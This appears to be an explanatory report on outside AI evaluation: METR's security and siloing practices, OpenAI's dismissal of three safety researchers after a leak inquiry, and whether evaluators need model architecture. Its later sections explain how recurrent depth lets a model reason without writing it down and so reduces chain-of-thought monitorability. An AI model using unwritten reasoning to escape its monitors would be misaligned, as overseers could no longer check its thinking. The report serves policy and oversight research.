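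METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR itself. Documents and chat channels carry their level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it. Software prevents staff from sharing a document outside METR unless somebody has explicitly marked it as shareable. Staff can log in only with a phishing-resistant method, and most services also require a preapproved device. If a security alert goes unresolved for 12 hours, the system escalates it.

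Many of the precautions are about conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. METR's policy warns them about naming projects in calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, talking in rooms with thin walls, and betting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. It encourages staff to report lapses and praises those who handle information carefully. Punishing every slip would probably lead staff to report fewer of them.

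These measures did not stop attackers from stealing one of METR's access keys the following month. The key worked only for public models, which shows why it is sensible to limit what each key can access. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I security certification, but that type of audit examines whether an organisation had suitable controls on a particular date, not whether they worked over a longer period. A developer should therefore ask for more recent evidence before it sends METR its most sensitive files.

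Siloing also makes METR's work harder to check. A researcher who might have spotted a mistake in the playful-panda evaluation may not know the evaluation exists. METR could reduce this risk by assigning each project one critic who has full access but no part in the work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Deep access also depends on employees knowing what they may tell outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak about model design.

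On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing information about its internal model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal.

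OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns and says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Any company would have reason to worry about disappearing messages, because it cannot later check what its staff told an outsider.

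All three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company, and say they received no written explanation. They also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* compares:

- Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice.
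- Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had shown Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, but had first removed company secrets and had OpenAI's permission to speak to him about it.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

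Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him. METR and Redwood Research, his previous employer, say they take confidentiality seriously.

It is not publicly known who spoke to The Information, or whether anyone gave Greenblatt secret design details. The article's accuracy is also unclear, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "confused". In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI did not mention Greenblatt or accuse the three of talking to the press. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels without revealing any secret. Even if they did break a rule, their criticism may have influenced how severely OpenAI treated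 them. Outsiders cannot tell what happened without the inquiry's findings.

This uncertainty can reduce what evaluators learn. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by providing an approved messaging service for contact with evaluators, listing the subjects that need permission, and putting permissions in writing. These measures would protect secrets better than a vague rule and give employees a defence if somebody later accuses them of leaking.

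### Whether outsiders should see the architecture

Anthropic withholds model design, the subject of the OpenAI inquiry, from METR's embedded team. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic excluded model architectures because they had a high risk of leaking, and a Reuters story carried by Channel NewsAsia also describes them as off limits. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property.

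Developers have a better argument for withholding a model's architecture than for withholding most other information. The architecture is valuable and easy to remember, and evaluators do not need it for many safety questions. They can measure how often a model gives dangerous help, test its safeguards or read the transcripts of an incident without knowing how its components fit together. A leak could also reduce safety. After the article about Astra, Pachocki said he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

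Critics reply that a model's design partly determines how much of its reasoning people can read. A language model passes text through a series of layers to produce a token, which is a word or part of one, then repeats the process with that token added to the text. A conventional model can do only a limited amount of reasoning between tokens, so it has to write out intermediate steps for a hard problem. Safety researchers read these steps, which are called the chain of thought.

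According to Understanding AI, Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can use the same layers two or more times before it writes anything. A 100-layer model that uses its layers twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory.

Suppose a problem requires 60,000 layer-steps in sequence. A model with 100 layers would have to produce 600 tokens to complete them. If it used its layers twice for each token, it would need 300 tokens, and if it used them 20 times, only 30. The trade-off between written and unwritten reasoning is less exact in real models, but someone monitoring the model would probably learn much less from 30 tokens than from 600.

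There is some evidence of such a change in Astra. OpenAI's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 20 per cent of such tasks, for example, Astra would complete about 68 per cent. More capable models may write down less of their reasoning whatever their design, so neither finding shows how much of the change is due to recurrent depth.

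Pachocki has answered that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the design itself has only modestly increased how much reasoning the models can do without writing it down. But outsiders cannot confirm the figure without seeing the design, and critics are more worried about later models that use their layers many more times.

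The exclusion therefore affects some safety claims much more than others. The table's verdicts are inferences from how these models work.

| Developer's claim | What outsiders can do without the architecture | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| "People can still read the model's reasoning" | Compare its written reasoning with its behaviour, and test it without a chain of thought | How much more unwritten reasoning the design allows |
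| "Our model does little more unwritten computation than older ones" | Look for indirect signs, such as success on hard problems without written steps | The claim itself |
| "The new model is similar enough to the last for the old assessment to apply" | Compare the two models' behaviour and training records | Whether a design change has made old tests or probes unreliable |
| "The models we are developing will be no harder to monitor" | Wait for a version they can test | Whether the company has already chosen a design that makes monitoring harder |

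Behavioural tests are a partial substitute for seeing the architecture. They revealed the decline in Astra's readability, but only after OpenAI had paid to train the model and had a strong reason to use it. An evaluator who knew the design earlier could have warned the company before training.

A developer could answer most of these questions without disclosing the full architecture. It could tell evaluators the maximum number of sequential steps between tokens, and whether the model passes information from one stage of its reasoning to the next in any form other than readable text. One or two members of a small team could check the answers against the code in a secure room and report only whether they were true. These facts might still give rivals a hint, but Pachocki has already published a rough version of the maximum number of steps.

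Companies will need some check of this kind if they agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Balesni and Greenblatt both drafted proposals for such an agreement, and OpenAI accepts that keeping reasoning readable would take an industry-wide commitment. A company that suspected a rival of secretly using a less readable design would be tempted to do the same, and outside evaluators could not reassure it if no developer let them examine its architecture.
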